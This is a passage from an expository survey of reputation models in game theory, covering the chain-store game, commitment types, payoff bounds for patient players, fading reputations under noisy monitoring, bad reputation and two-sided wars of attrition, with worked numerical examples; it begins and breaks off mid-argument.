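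With so many types, a single probability cannot describe everything the entrants believe, so Milgrom and Roberts measure reputation by the highest cut-off at which the incumbent has fought. An incumbent that has fought in markets with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 has shown that it ranks above 0.5 or fights automatically. If it accommodates once, it loses its reputation and every later entrant enters.

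An example with invented numbers shows how the cut-offs arise. Suppose the cost of a fight falls evenly from 1.1 at rank 0 to 0.1 at rank 1, the entrants' alternatives are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.1. The example ignores discounting and the automatic accommodator.

Suppose that entrant 2 enters, and that a share *u* of the rational incumbents would fight it. After a fight, entrant 1 knows that it faces either a rational incumbent or the automatic fighter, and that only the automatic fighter would fight again. It therefore puts the chance of a second fight at 0.1 / (0.1 + *u*). Because the alternatives are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this is also the chance that entrant 1 stays out, in which case the incumbent would earn 1.

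The incumbent exactly at the cut-off pays 0.1 + *u* for its fight, and this must equal what it expects to gain. So 0.1 + *u* is the square root of 0.1, about 0.32, and *u* is about 0.22. The same reasoning gives the cut-offs for earlier markets:

| Market | Cut-off | Highest cost at which a rational incumbent fights | Share of rational incumbents that fight | Chance of a fight, if nobody has entered before |
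|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | any | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 82% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 51% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 22% | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | none | 0% | 9% |

The pattern is the same as in Kreps and Wilson, where the incumbent is certain to fight early on and fights less often towards the end, but nobody has to randomise. Each incumbent has a definite best response, and the entrant is uncertain only because it does not know the incumbent's cost. Milgrom and Roberts also proved that their equilibrium is the game's only sequential equilibrium, without needing a plausibility condition on beliefs.

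Fights can also break out early. Before anyone has entered, a potential entrant with a poor alternative may come in, hoping that the incumbent accommodates automatically. If the incumbent fights, everyone learns that it does not, and later entrants in a long sequence regard another fight as certain or nearly so. Milgrom and Roberts also allow for entrants whose alternatives are so bad that they enter even when they are sure of a fight. Their incumbent therefore has to fight now and then, whereas the Kreps–Wilson incumbent may face no entry for a long time at the start.

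Doubt about costs could not produce these effects without the automatic fighter. If ε were 0, every incumbent would accommodate in market 1, the last market, whatever its cost, and Selten's induction would apply. The entrants must therefore give some probability to an incumbent that would fight even in that market.

Even a tiny probability of a vindictive type can affect how entrants respond to a fight. With two markets and ε at one in a million, only about nine in a million rational incumbents would fight entrant 2 in the example above. After such a fight, entrant 1 would still stay out with a probability of about one in ten. So as ε shrinks, the incumbent's behaviour approaches what Selten's induction predicts, but the entrants' response to a fight does not.

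### How many entrants an incumbent must fight

Suppose an incumbent fights every entrant, whatever it costs. Milgrom and Roberts calculated how many entrants could come in before the rest give up.

Write β(0) for the value of staying out to the entrant with the poorest alternative, and suppose that it is above 0. Even this entrant comes in only if it puts the chance of a fight at 1 − β(0) or less. A fight then rules out all the incumbents that would have accommodated, which leaves at most a fraction 1 − β(0) of the weight that the entrants had given to the incumbents still possible. The weight ε on the automatic fighter always survives. The weight starts at no more than 1 + ε once the automatic accommodator is set aside, and it can never fall below ε, so the number of entries *k* satisfies

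*k* < ln[ε/(1 + ε)] / ln[1 − β(0)].

If β(0) is 0.75, each fight divides the remaining weight by at least four. The incumbent then meets at most 4 entrants for ε = 10⁻³, 9 for ε = 10⁻⁶, and 14 for ε = 10⁻⁹. Making the automatic fighter a thousand times less likely raises this maximum by only five, whatever the length of the row.

In the running example, the limits rise to 9, 19 and 29 entries. An entrant there gains 0.5 if the incumbent accommodates and loses 0.5 if it fights, so β is 0.5 and each fight only halves the weight. With 20 towns and a prior of one in a million, an incumbent that kept fighting could go through almost all the towns before it benefited.

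### When the entrants know the incumbent is rational

Milgrom and Roberts built a small example to show that entrants can fear a fight even when they know that the incumbent would lose by it. There are two entrants, and entrant 2 moves first. There are three equally likely situations, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the players have different information about which one they are in:

| Situation | Incumbent | Incumbent knows it is in | Entrant 2 knows it is in | Entrant 1 knows it is in |
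|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Fights automatically | *a* | *a* | *a* or *b* |
| *b* | Rational | *b* or *c* | *b* | *a* or *b* |
| *c* | Rational | *b* or *c* | *c* | *c* |

The rational incumbent gets 1 from an unchallenged market, 0 from sharing and −0.2 from fighting. An entrant gets 1 if the incumbent accommodates it, 0 if the incumbent fights, and 0.8 if it stays out.

In situation *c*, both entrants know that the incumbent is rational. The incumbent also knows that it is rational, but it can't tell *b* from *c*, so it doesn't know whether entrant 1 has found out.

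If entrant 2 enters and the incumbent accommodates it, entrant 1 knows in either situation that the incumbent is rational. Entrant 1 therefore enters, and the incumbent ends with 0.

If the incumbent fights entrant 2 instead, entrant 1 still can't tell in *b* whether the incumbent fights automatically. Entering would give entrant 1 an even chance of 0 or 1, an average of 0.5, so it prefers the 0.8 from staying out. The incumbent finishes with −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. In *c*, entrant 1 is not fooled and enters, leaving the incumbent with −0.2. Since *b* and *c* are equally likely, fighting gives the incumbent 0.3 on average, so it fights.

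Entrant 2 can follow this reasoning, so it stays out, even in *c*. In that state, entrant 2 knows that the incumbent would gain nothing by fighting, because entrant 1 will enter regardless. But the incumbent does not know this, and would fight. Entrant 2 therefore has good reason to expect a fight, even though it is common knowledge between the two of them that the incumbent is rational.

In *c*, nobody thinks that the incumbent might be an automatic fighter, but the incumbent thinks that entrant 1 might think so, and this is enough. The automatic fighter is still needed, because in *b* entrant 1 would enter after a fight if it gave the automatic fighter a probability below 20 per cent. The three situations don't have to be equally likely. The same equilibrium exists if *a* has a probability of 5 per cent, *b* 19.5 per cent and *c* 75.5 per cent.

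The example supports Kreps and Wilson's remark that weakening the common-knowledge assumption very slightly can be enough for reputation to matter. Rivals may plausibly know a firm's costs, but it is much harder to believe that each is certain of what all the others know, and that the firm is certain of this too.

### Can the theorist get any answer?

Kreps and Wilson raised an objection to their own analysis. They suspected that by cleverly choosing the entrants' small uncertainty "one can get out of a game-theoretic analysis whatever one wishes", though they had no theorem to prove it. They added that nothing in game theory helps with the choice.

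The running example, with its 20 towns and prior of 0.1, turns out very differently if the unusual incumbent fights only in odd-numbered markets and accommodates in even-numbered ones. A rational incumbent then has reason to copy that pattern, because if it fights an even-numbered entrant or accommodates an odd-numbered one, it reveals that it is rational and earns nothing more. All ten even-numbered entrants can therefore enter safely.

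The ten odd-numbered markets work like a separate chain-store game, with the last three exposed to entry. The rational incumbent expects to earn 7 × 1.5 = 10.5, compared with 25.5 when the entrants feared a type that always fights. If the only unusual type were one that always accommodates, the rational incumbent would earn nothing. The prior probability of the unusual type is 0.1 in all three cases.

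Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a folk theorem for two players in a long but finite game. A *folk theorem* is a result that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the others could force it down to. Such results made the endless game uninformative because they allow so many outcomes. In the finite version, for any such payoffs and any small probability that a player is "crazy", the crazy behaviour can be specified so that, if the game is long enough, an equilibrium exists with average payoffs as close as one likes to those chosen.

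The proof is simplest for payoffs that both players prefer to those of an equilibrium of the single-round game. A crazy player makes the moves that produce these payoffs as long as everyone has done their part, and after any deviation it plays the single-round equilibrium in every later round. Sane players do the same until near the end, because deviating would reveal that they are sane and they would lose the better payoffs.

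Fudenberg and Maskin concluded that, in a formal sense, the finite game with doubts and the endless game give the same results. This removes part of the apparent advantage of the 1982 models. The finite chain-store game has a single reasonable equilibrium once the theorist has specified the vindictive type, but choosing that type is as arbitrary as choosing among the equilibria of the endless game.

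The theorem has limits as an objection to the chain-store result. Its players all stay for the whole game, whereas Selten's entrants each appear once. The odd-and-even example shows, however, that the problem remains with separate entrants. The general proof also uses elaborate crazy types, who punish a departure from the agreed moves for a fixed number of rounds and then return to those moves. Later in the game, they no longer react immediately, but remember who departed and punish the offender in the closing rounds. The result also depends on players' beliefs, and it fails if a player who sees an unexpected departure always concludes that the opponent is sane.

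Fudenberg and Maskin suggested that the method still has a use despite their theorem, because one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking what sort of irrationality it requires. The chain-store result does well by that standard. People can readily imagine a firm that fights every entrant out of pride, policy or low costs, but it is hard to think of a motive for fighting only in the odd-numbered towns. But this judgement about firms has to come from outside the theory.

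### Deterrence without unusual types

Rosenthal wanted to avoid such choices by treating the game as a decision problem. Each player estimates how likely the others are to make each later move, much as they would estimate the chance of rain, and then works backward from the end using those estimates. The others' moves are uncertain because they may make mistakes, find a full analysis not worth the effort, or have a different idea of what is rational.

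Rosenthal asked people to imagine a choice between taking *x* dollars and letting a stranger decide what they get. The stranger can either give you a million dollars and himself one dollar, or give both of you nothing. A stranger who prefers more money to less will give you the million. Yet most people Rosenthal asked would accept somewhat less than a million to avoid relying on the stranger.

Small doubts of this kind can grow over a long game. In another of Rosenthal's examples, two players take turns to stop or continue, and each does slightly better by stopping now than by letting the other stop next. Under ordinary backward induction, the first player stops at once. Rosenthal instead supposed that players are more likely to choose the better move the more they gain from it. The last player then stops with probability 0.9. Because the last player might continue, the player before finds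 continuing more attractive and stops with probability only 0.78. The chance of continuing rises further at earlier moves until it reaches 1.

Rosenthal expected the same build-up in the chain-store game, but his sketch doesn't explain why a fight would deter later entrants. The later markets offer the same payoffs whether the incumbent fights now or accommodates. If the players' estimates depend only on payoffs, a fight now doesn't change what later entrants do, and the incumbent still loses by fighting. Deterrence can work only if later entrants who see a fight think another is more likely.

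If they do, the incumbent in the running example should fight if it expects to deter at least two-thirds of an entrant on average. Rosenthal offered no general method for forming such expectations and admitted that this was a major gap. Kreps and Wilson granted that his approach can produce the intuitive outcome. They acknowledged that it needs special assumptions about how entrants behave, while their own needs special assumptions about what entrants know.

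Trockel objected that the 1982 models change the question, because they do not show how deterrence could arise when everyone knows the payoffs, as Selten specified. In Trockel's own version, the store secretly picks its response before the competitor moves, and the competitor is unsure only about which one the store picked. He imagined a store that fights the first seven competitors, after which the next nine stay out. In Selten's units, the store earns 9 × 5 = 45 from those 16 towns, already more than the 40 it would get by accommodating in all 20.

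This deterrence fails if a competitor who means to stay out sometimes enters by accident, however rarely. In a single town, a store that has picked "fight" then earns 2 less than if it had picked "accommodate" whenever this happens, and the same otherwise, so "accommodate" is the better choice. Trockel acknowledged that entry and accommodation remain the only equilibrium that withstands such mistakes. In the Kreps–Wilson model, by contrast, a rational incumbent that faces an accidental entry early in the row still wants to fight.

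Trockel also accepted several equilibria. He argued that people differ in credulity, optimism and obstinacy, so the same fight may frighten one competitor and not another, and theory should not force a single answer. He hoped that a theory of learning would narrow the possibilities. Without one, his approach has the same weakness as Rosenthal's, because the store can't use it to predict how many fights it will take.

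### Which types deserve to be taken seriously?

Milgrom and Roberts proposed a test for which doubts about the incumbent a theorist may attribute to entrants. A theory about the incumbent is *robust* if the behaviour that results when entrants take it seriously does not refute it. If entrants think that the incumbent may be an automatic fighter, a rational incumbent will fight early entrants, which is consistent with their theory. The theory that the incumbent may be an automatic accommodator fails the test, because the first fight rules that out.

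Milgrom and Roberts said only that they planned to explore the idea, and the test as they stated it is sensible but weak. The type that fights only in odd-numbered markets also passes it, because the rational incumbent copies that pattern too.

A related complaint is that commitment types are simply assumed, so the theory explains rational behaviour by assuming irrational players. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) gave the most thorough answer in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*. They noted that the complaint matters little for entry deterrence, where an incumbent that prefers fighting in every market is enough. It matters more in the repeated prisoners' dilemma, where the best-known result relies on a player who may be bound to *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Changing the payoffs of a single round does not directly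 produce such a player, only players who always cooperate or always cheat.

Weinstein and Yildiz showed how to replace any commitment type with a "twin" that follows the same plan because it is trying to maximise its total payoff. The twin does not know its own payoffs. It thinks it is probably facing an ordinary opponent, in which case it gets zero whatever it does, so it plans for a few unlikely opponents instead. Their moves will show the twin which of its actions are good, and they will reward or punish it for what it does. Weinstein and Yildiz arranged these opponents' behaviour so that the prescribed plan is the only one the twin can justify. The total probability of the extra opponents can be as small as one likes, and the ordinary players behave exactly as they did when facing the commitment type.

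The construction requires some players to be unsure of their own payoffs, which is an odd assumption about a firm that has been in business for years. It also requires that the payoffs of a single round can vary substantially. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that small variations have no effect in games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding moves that are worse whatever the others do. Players of those games repeat the single-round solution in every round, however many there are. The chain-store game also needs a large variation, because entrants must allow for an incumbent that prefers fighting, not just one that dislikes it slightly less.

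So a commitment type need not be irrational. But the rational twins don't make it easier to choose which type to assume, because Weinstein and Yildiz can build a twin for any plan, including the odd-and-even pattern. They also showed that the two kinds of model can predict almost identical play, so a researcher who sees only the players' moves could not rule out one without ruling out the other.

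The theorist can include more than one type. Milgrom and Roberts noted that entrants could also suspect that the incumbent will fight until some number of markets remain and then stop for good. Adding all such types at once would not change the equilibrium in any important way, as long as the automatic fighter still had positive probability.

The same holds in many of the markets when the rival type is the odd-and-even type from the running example, which fights only in odd-numbered markets. Suppose the entrants assign a probability of 0.1 to this type and another 0.1 to one that always fights. If entrant 20 enters, a rational incumbent can imitate either type. Accommodating would at best convince everyone that it is the odd-and-even type, which would keep the ten odd-numbered entrants out and earn it 15. Fighting costs 1 but leaves the entrants with a probability of at least 0.11 that it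 always fights, which is enough to keep the next 16 out and earn it at least 23 after that cost. The rational incumbent therefore fights, and entrant 20 stays out. Fighting remains the better choice in every market down to market 10, so at least the first 11 entrants stay out.

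## How much a reputation is worth and how long it lasts

The 1982 results describe the equilibrium of a particular game with particular unusual types. If the types change, the theorist has to solve the game again, which is usually hopeless with dozens of types. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided this problem by working out only the least that a patient incumbent can earn in any equilibrium, whatever else the entrants suspect about it. This did not require working out how the players behave.

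The result applies to an infinite sequence of entrants who each play once. The entrants assign a prior probability δ > 0 to a vindictive type that always fights entry. They can divide the remaining probability in any way among the rational type and any other types.

### The least a patient incumbent can earn

Suppose the incumbent fights every entry. As in the finite game, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most *b*. Since the vindictive type is certain to fight, each fight multiplies the reputation by at least 1/*b*, whatever the other types would have done. If an entrant stays out, the reputation doesn't change.

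After *k* fights the reputation is therefore at least δ/*b*ᵏ. A probability can't exceed 1, so

*k* ≤ ln δ / ln *b*.

With δ = 0.001 and *b* = 0.5 the right-hand side is 9.97, so at most nine entrants ever come in.

The worst timing for the incumbent is to face all these entries at the start, when payoffs count most. It then loses 1 in each of the first *k* markets and earns *a* in every later one. Averaged over all markets, with later payoffs discounted by ρ per period, this comes to

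−(1 − ρᵏ) + *a*ρᵏ = (1 + *a*)ρᵏ − 1.

With *a* = 1.5, ρ = 0.99 and *k* = 9, the average is 2.5 × 0.9135 − 1, or about 1.28 per market out of a possible 1.5.

A rational incumbent can always fight every entry, which would give it a payoff of at least 1.28. It would switch to that plan from any plan that gave it less, so its payoff in every equilibrium is at least 1.28.

| Prior | Most entries the incumbent has to fight | Least average payoff, ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.999 |
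|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.45 |

The zeros mark cases where the formula gives a negative bound, which is uninformative because the incumbent can always get 0 by accommodating everyone. At ρ = 0.99 the bound stays positive until the prior falls to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

Milgrom and Roberts had also counted how many entrants an incumbent must fight, but only in the equilibrium of their own model. The result here holds in any Nash equilibrium, with no extra condition on beliefs. Because the vindictive type always fights, an unbroken run of fights has a positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies throughout the run. Wolitzky points out that the players needn't even be in equilibrium, as long as the entrants respond optimally to some plan the rational incumbent might have and the rational incumbent responds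 optimally to them.

This rules out many of the equilibria that made the endless game uninformative. With a prior of 0.001 and ρ = 0.99, it rules out the equilibrium in which everyone enters and the incumbent always accommodates, because the incumbent's payoff there is 0. It also rules out one in which entrants take every second market, where the payoff is about 0.75.

It also partly answers the objection that a theorist can get any result by choosing the right unusual type. Suppose the entrants give a probability of 0.3 to an incumbent that fights only in odd-numbered markets and just 0.001 to one that always fights. The bound is still 1.28. The theorist only has to include a type that always fights, rather than pick a single type. In their survey of the field, *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) still wanted a better account of which unusual types are likely.

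A player's *Stackelberg action* is the fixed action it would most like to commit to publicly. In the chain-store game this is fighting, which would earn the incumbent *a* in every market. Fudenberg and Levine showed more generally that as a player becomes more patient, the lower bound on its payoff approaches what this commitment would earn.

The theorem allows for equilibria in which the incumbent does not always fight, since it may have an even better strategy. The entrants have to expect a fight, but they don't have to be convinced that the incumbent is vindictive.

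### Fights that entrants see only indistinctly

The proof assumes that everyone can tell a fight from an accommodation. Real entrants may see only that prices fell, which could also happen because demand was weak. A reputation can then fall after a fight and rise after an accommodation.

The effect of such noise is clearest in a game where the incumbent has to act every time. Suppose that each night a landowner decides whether to patrol while a new poacher decides whether to come. The landowner gets 3, minus 1 if he patrols and minus 2 if a poacher comes. A poacher gains 1 if there is no patrol and loses 1 if there is, so he stays away when he thinks a patrol is more likely than not. On any single night, the landowner does better not to patrol. Mailath and Samuelson's version has the same structure, but the landowner is a firm that may cut corners and the poachers are its customers.

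The next morning everyone hears a report on whether the landowner patrolled, and the report is right two times in three. Mailath and Samuelson's analysis implies that if the poachers know the landowner is rational, he never patrols, a poacher comes every night, and the landowner earns 1.

Suppose the poachers now give a probability of 0.001 to a vindictive landowner who patrols every night. Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1992 that their bound still holds under noise of this kind. Mailath and Samuelson present a shorter proof by Olivier Gossner, which uses *relative entropy* to measure how badly the poachers forecast the reports. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happened and the probability the forecaster gave it.

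If the landowner patrols every night, the poachers' expected forecast errors, added up over all nights, can't exceed −ln δ, which is 6.9 here, because the poachers give a small weight to the vindictive type. A poacher comes only if he thinks the probability of a patrol is at most 1/2, so he expects a report of a patrol with probability at most 1/2. The true probability of a report is 2/3, which makes his error at least 0.057. The expected number of nights with a poacher is therefore at most 6.9/0.057, or about 122.

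If the poachers could see patrols exactly, each such night would mean an error of at least ln 2, or 0.69, and the limit would be just under ten. The noise therefore makes the reputation take about twelve times as long to build. A landowner with ρ = 0.99 is guaranteed at least 1.80 out of 2 when patrols are perfectly visible, but the bound gives him no useful guarantee when reports are this noisy. With ρ = 0.999, he is guaranteed about 1.76 even with the noise, well above the 1 he would earn if the poachers knew his type.

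### Why the reputation fades anyway

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this kind of reputation can't last when observation is noisy. In every Nash equilibrium, if the landowner is rational, the poachers almost certainly find out eventually.

To see why, suppose that his reputation did last. After years of reports, the poachers could still be unsure of his type only if they believed that a rational landowner patrols just as a vindictive one does. They would then stay away, and a bad report would hardly change their minds, because they would assume it was mistaken. Sooner or later the landowner would realise this and skip a patrol, since this would barely harm him. But the poachers can work out that a rational landowner would do this, and from then on the reports help them tell the types apart. Each skipped patrol does little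 damage to his reputation, but repeated ones eventually destroy it.

When everyone sees the patrols exactly, a single lapse proves that the landowner is rational, and the poachers can respond by coming every night. The threat of this can keep him patrolling forever. Cripps and colleagues therefore treat noise in what the poachers see as essential to their result. With such noise, the only reputations that last are for behaviour that is already an equilibrium of the single-night game.

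The original chain-store game is partly protected, because their theorem assumes that the public record carries information about the incumbent whatever its opponents do. An entrant who stays out adds nothing to that record. Once an incumbent's reputation is above *b*, nobody enters, so the reputation stays where it is. The reputation is again at risk if the incumbent has to keep acting tough, or if some entrants come in regardless, as in the model of Milgrom and Roberts.

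The lower bound and the fading result are compatible because they concern different stretches of time. The bound applies to the landowner's average payoff as calculated on the first night, and it becomes useful when he is patient enough for the given prior. The fading result holds his patience fixed and describes what happens as the nights go on without end. At ρ = 0.99, everything after night 500 makes up less than 1 per cent of his average payoff, so losing his reputation on night 501 would hardly reduce that payoff as calculated on night 1.

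The lower bound on the player's expected payoff does not protect him once he has lost his reputation. Each period starts a new game whose prior is his current reputation, and if that prior is low enough, the bound is worthless. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium of their example in which the player's expected payoff at the outset is above 1.75, yet with probability arbitrarily close to 1 he eventually stops making any effort and never resumes.

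The distant future matters less to the landowner, who discounts it, than to a poacher born into it. As Cripps and colleagues remark, short-lived players may care a good deal about when their turn comes, and late challengers to a tough-looking incumbent do better than early ones. A researcher who comes across a long-running contest often doesn't know when it began, so the late stages may also better indicate what she will observe.

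### New owners and lasting doubt

Reputations do seem to matter in long-running relationships. Mailath and Samuelson argue that reputations fade because people with unlimited informative evidence eventually learn anything that stays fixed. A reputation can therefore last only if what people are learning about changes or the evidence runs out.

Suppose that each night there is a small chance that the landowner sells to a new owner, whose type is drawn afresh from the prior, and that the poachers don't notice the sale. However many lapses they have heard about, they know that the estate may have just changed hands, so the owner's reputation can never fall below the chance of a sale multiplied by the prior.

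A patient player can build a reputation even if that minimum probability is tiny. Mehmet Ekmekci, Gossner and Andrea Wilson worked out the resulting lower bound on the player's average payoff after every possible history, and Mailath and Samuelson reproduce it. With the noisy reports, a prior of 0.001 and ρ = 0.999, a sale once in a thousand nights guarantees the owner an average of about 1.48 from any night onwards. If sales happen only once in a million nights, the guarantee falls to about 1.27. Cripps and colleagues had themselves suggested that models of lasting reputation should include a continuing source of uncertainty about types.

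Even so, a lasting reputation does not require steady toughness. Christopher Phelan studied a model in which types can change and everyone sees each action exactly, and found an equilibrium in which players build up reputations and then use them up. Suppose the estate changes hands on 5 per cent of nights and a fifth of new owners are vindictive. The morning after a missed patrol, the owner's reputation is 0.01. A rational owner then patrols just often enough to leave the poachers undecided. Five patrols in a row bring his reputation to 0.51, at which point the poachers stay away and he stops patrolling at once. Only about 1.5 per cent of rational owners who start from 0.01 would patrol on all five nights.

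In these models the type changes by chance. In *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025), the observers instead choose whether to replace the player they observe. Each period a new voter keeps the politician in office or replaces him with an unknown one. A good politician always works hard, while an opportunist likes office and dislikes effort. Voters see only a noisy measure of performance.

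If effort is only a small burden, performance is easy to judge and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists work in every period. In other equilibria, opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, and voters sometimes dismiss a politician with a good record because they expect an opportunist with that record to shirk more than a newcomer would.

When conditions are too poor for any equilibrium to keep opportunists working all the time, voters in every equilibrium eventually remove each opportunist and settle on a good politician, whom they keep forever. If the job were to fight challengers, the "good" politician would be the vindictive type. Employers who can dismiss their defenders might then end up with one who actually likes fighting, whereas an incumbent who couldn't be dismissed would only have imitated that type.

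### Opponents with short memories

If opponents can see only part of a player's record, the evidence behind the player's reputation eventually drops out of view. Qingmin Liu studied opponents who must pay to look into a player's past. Mailath and Samuelson work through a simple case in which each opponent sees only the last move. Mailath and Samuelson assume a prior of at least one half, which Liu's general model does not need.

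In the estate example, a poacher who hears that the owner patrolled last night stays away, so a rational owner takes the night off and earns 3. The next poacher hears about the missed patrol and knows that the owner is rational. The owner now patrols with probability one half. The poacher is indifferent and stays away with probability (2ρ − 1)/(2ρ), which is 0.44 at ρ = 0.9. Once the owner patrols again, the missed patrol no longer affects his reputation, and the cycle restarts.

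Over the long run, a rational owner patrols one night in three. If he starts with a clean record, his expected average payoff is exactly 2, the same as if he had committed to patrolling every night. His opponents know how a rational owner behaves, but he can still catch them out because they can't tell whether last night's patrol came from a vindictive owner or from a rational one rebuilding his reputation.

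Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz extended the idea to opponents who see the last *K* periods. As Wolitzky describes the result, opponents trust the player a little more with each period since it last exploited them, and after *K* periods without exploitation, the player exploits them again. If *K* is large enough, a patient player can expect nearly its full commitment payoff after any history.

Longer memories don't always lead to better behaviour. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), by Harry Pei, assumes that opponents see only how many times the player took each action in the last *K* periods, not the order of those actions or how long the game has gone on. Pei proved a reputation result that holds for any *K*. He also showed that a patient player takes its highest action, such as full effort, in almost all periods of every equilibrium if and only if *K* is below a cut-off. The opponents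 also get nearly their best possible outcome in exactly those cases. This last result can't carry over to entry deterrence, because entrants would most like the incumbent to accommodate them.

Short records can also do harm when opponents learn from one another. If customers see little of a seller's past and rely on what earlier customers bought, their mistrust can persist even though the seller is patient. Similarly, entrants who mostly copy other entrants might keep entering a market even though the incumbent has fought many times.

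A reputation can also last because someone deliberately restricts the public record. Ekmekci studied a ratings agency that sees all the noisy evidence about a firm but publishes only one of a few grades. In one equilibrium, customers trust the firm when its grade is high, and bad results occasionally lead to a low grade, which punishes the firm. Customers never get enough information to learn the firm's type, so the reputation is permanent.

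Opponents may also misread a complete record. Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson assumed that opponents think a rational player acts tough with the same probability in every period, so they look only at how often the player has taken each action. A patient player can act tough until they back down, and then do so again whenever the share of tough actions is about to fall too low. The opponents never learn the player's type, however much they see, because their model of the player is wrong.

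A player that can change its name can also abandon its reputation and start again. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models markets for AI agents that have no persistent identity. In one version, misconduct lowers an agent's score but leaves its accumulated track record in place, while in another both return to their starting values. Agents with strong reputations and long records get more business in these markets, which produces more evidence about them. A reputation for toughness usually reduces the evidence, because the more entrants fear an incumbent, the fewer fights there are to observe. A feared incumbent that changed its name would therefore have little recent evidence with which to rebuild its reputation.

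### When opponents can refuse to deal

Fudenberg and Levine's bound is conditional. If the players move one after the other in each round, an opponent's choice may hide what the long-lived player would have done.

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a game in which a customer decides whether to buy, and then a firm decides how hard to work. If the customer buys, high effort gives both a payoff of 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. If she doesn't buy, both get 0. Suppose customers expect low effort and never buy. The firm then has no chance to prove them wrong, even if they think it might be a type that always works hard. This can be an equilibrium however patient the firm is, so there is no useful lower bound on the firm's payoff.

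In the chain-store game, too, no one sees how the incumbent would have responded to an entrant that stays out. This doesn't hurt the incumbent, because it wants entrants to stay out and can fight any that come in. A firm that needs customers can be stuck with their mistrust, because it can't show that it is trustworthy if they stay away.

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in 2003 that concern for reputation can make matters worse still, which they called *bad reputation*. In their example, half the cars brought to a mechanic need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repair he did but not whether the car needed it.

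Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one −2. If honest mechanics always did the right repair, motorists would hire as long as the chance of a bad mechanic was below 2/3. But if that chance were 0.6, one engine replacement would raise it to 0.75 and end the mechanic's business, so a patient honest mechanic would rather do a tune-up, even on a car that needs a new engine. A mechanic who tunes up every car, though, is worth −0.5 to the average motorist, the same as one who replaces every engine, so nobody hires him.

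Business therefore already fails when the chance of a bad mechanic is above 1/2. By the same argument, an engine replacement is now too risky for an honest mechanic when the chance is above 1/3, then above 1/5, then above 1/9, and so on towards zero. Motorists could still hire at those levels only if the mechanic valued his future business so little that he would risk it to make an honest repair. So however small the motorists' doubt about him, an honest mechanic who is patient enough earns almost nothing on average. He would do better if he cared less about the future, or if nobody kept a record of his repairs.

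The wish to look different from a bad type can help customers as well as hurt them. In an earlier model by Mailath and Samuelson, a competent firm works hard to show that it isn't inept, and its customers benefit from the effort. Such an equilibrium exists if effort costs the firm little enough and there is always a chance that an inept owner will take over without customers noticing. Without that risk, customers would become so sure of the firm that one bad result would hardly change their opinion, and the firm would have little reason to keep working hard. The mechanic's case differs because the repair that makes him look honest is sometimes the wrong one for the customer he is serving.

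The bad reputation problem doesn't affect an incumbent that only wants to deter entry. Such an incumbent wants to resemble the type its opponents fear, because it earns *a* if they refuse to deal with it. The problem arises for people hired to be tough. Suppose clients worry that a lawyer may be the sort who takes every case to trial. A sensible lawyer might then settle cases she ought to fight, to avoid looking like that sort, and clients who foresaw this would not hire her.

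## Fights in which both sides have a reputation to protect

The challengers discussed so far had no reputation to protect. Either everyone knew their payoffs or each had only one chance to enter, so none could gain by entering just to look tough. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single entrant that can enter repeatedly and may itself be vindictive. Deterrence then takes more fighting, because each side holds out in the hope that the other is bluffing, and two rational firms can end up fighting for most of the game.

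### The two-sided model

A rational entrant has the same payoffs as before. A vindictive entrant has *b* above 1, so it gains from entering even if the incumbent fights, and it always enters. Let *p* be the probability that the incumbent is vindictive and *q* the probability that the entrant is. Each firm knows only its own type.

An entrant that stays out even once shows that it is rational. The game then becomes the earlier one, and the entrant stays out almost to the end. An incumbent that accommodates once loses its reputation for good, as before. So a rational firm only has to decide when to give in if the other side has not. This is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both sides take losses for as long as they stay in and the first to quit loses the prize.

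The game is very tedious to solve with ordinary rounds, so Kreps and Wilson split the markets into smaller, more frequent rounds until time is continuous. In the running example, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, the 20 markets become 20 units of time. During a fight the incumbent loses 1 per unit of time and a rational entrant loses 0.5. If the entrant gives in with *t* units left, the incumbent earns 1.5*t* over the rest of the game and the entrant earns 0. If the incumbent gives in, a rational entrant earns 0.5*t* and the incumbent earns 0.

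Once the fight is under way, rational firms give in at random moments, so each must be indifferent between quitting now and holding out a little longer. With *t* units of time left, the incumbent loses 1 per unit of time by fighting and wins 1.5*t* if the entrant gives in. The entrant's side must therefore give in at a rate of 1/(1.5*t*), which is about 3.3 per cent per unit at the start, when 20 units remain, and 6.7 per cent halfway through. The entrant loses 0.5 per unit and wins 0.5*t* if the incumbent gives in, so the incumbent's side must give in at a rate of 1/*t*, which is 5 per cent at the start and 10 per cent halfway through.

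These rates are averages over both types, though only rational firms ever give in. A firm that keeps fighting therefore looks more and more likely to be vindictive, and by Bayes' rule its reputation grows at the rate at which its side gives in. For general payoffs, *p* grows at rate (1 − *b*)/(*bt*) and *q* at rate 1/(*at*).

Both reputations must reach 1 at the same moment. Suppose the incumbent's got there first. A rational entrant would then know that it could not win and would quit on the spot. But a rational incumbent that was about to give in just before that moment would have done better to wait, so it would not have given in, and its reputation would not have reached 1. Together with the two growth rates, this fixes the path that the reputations follow:

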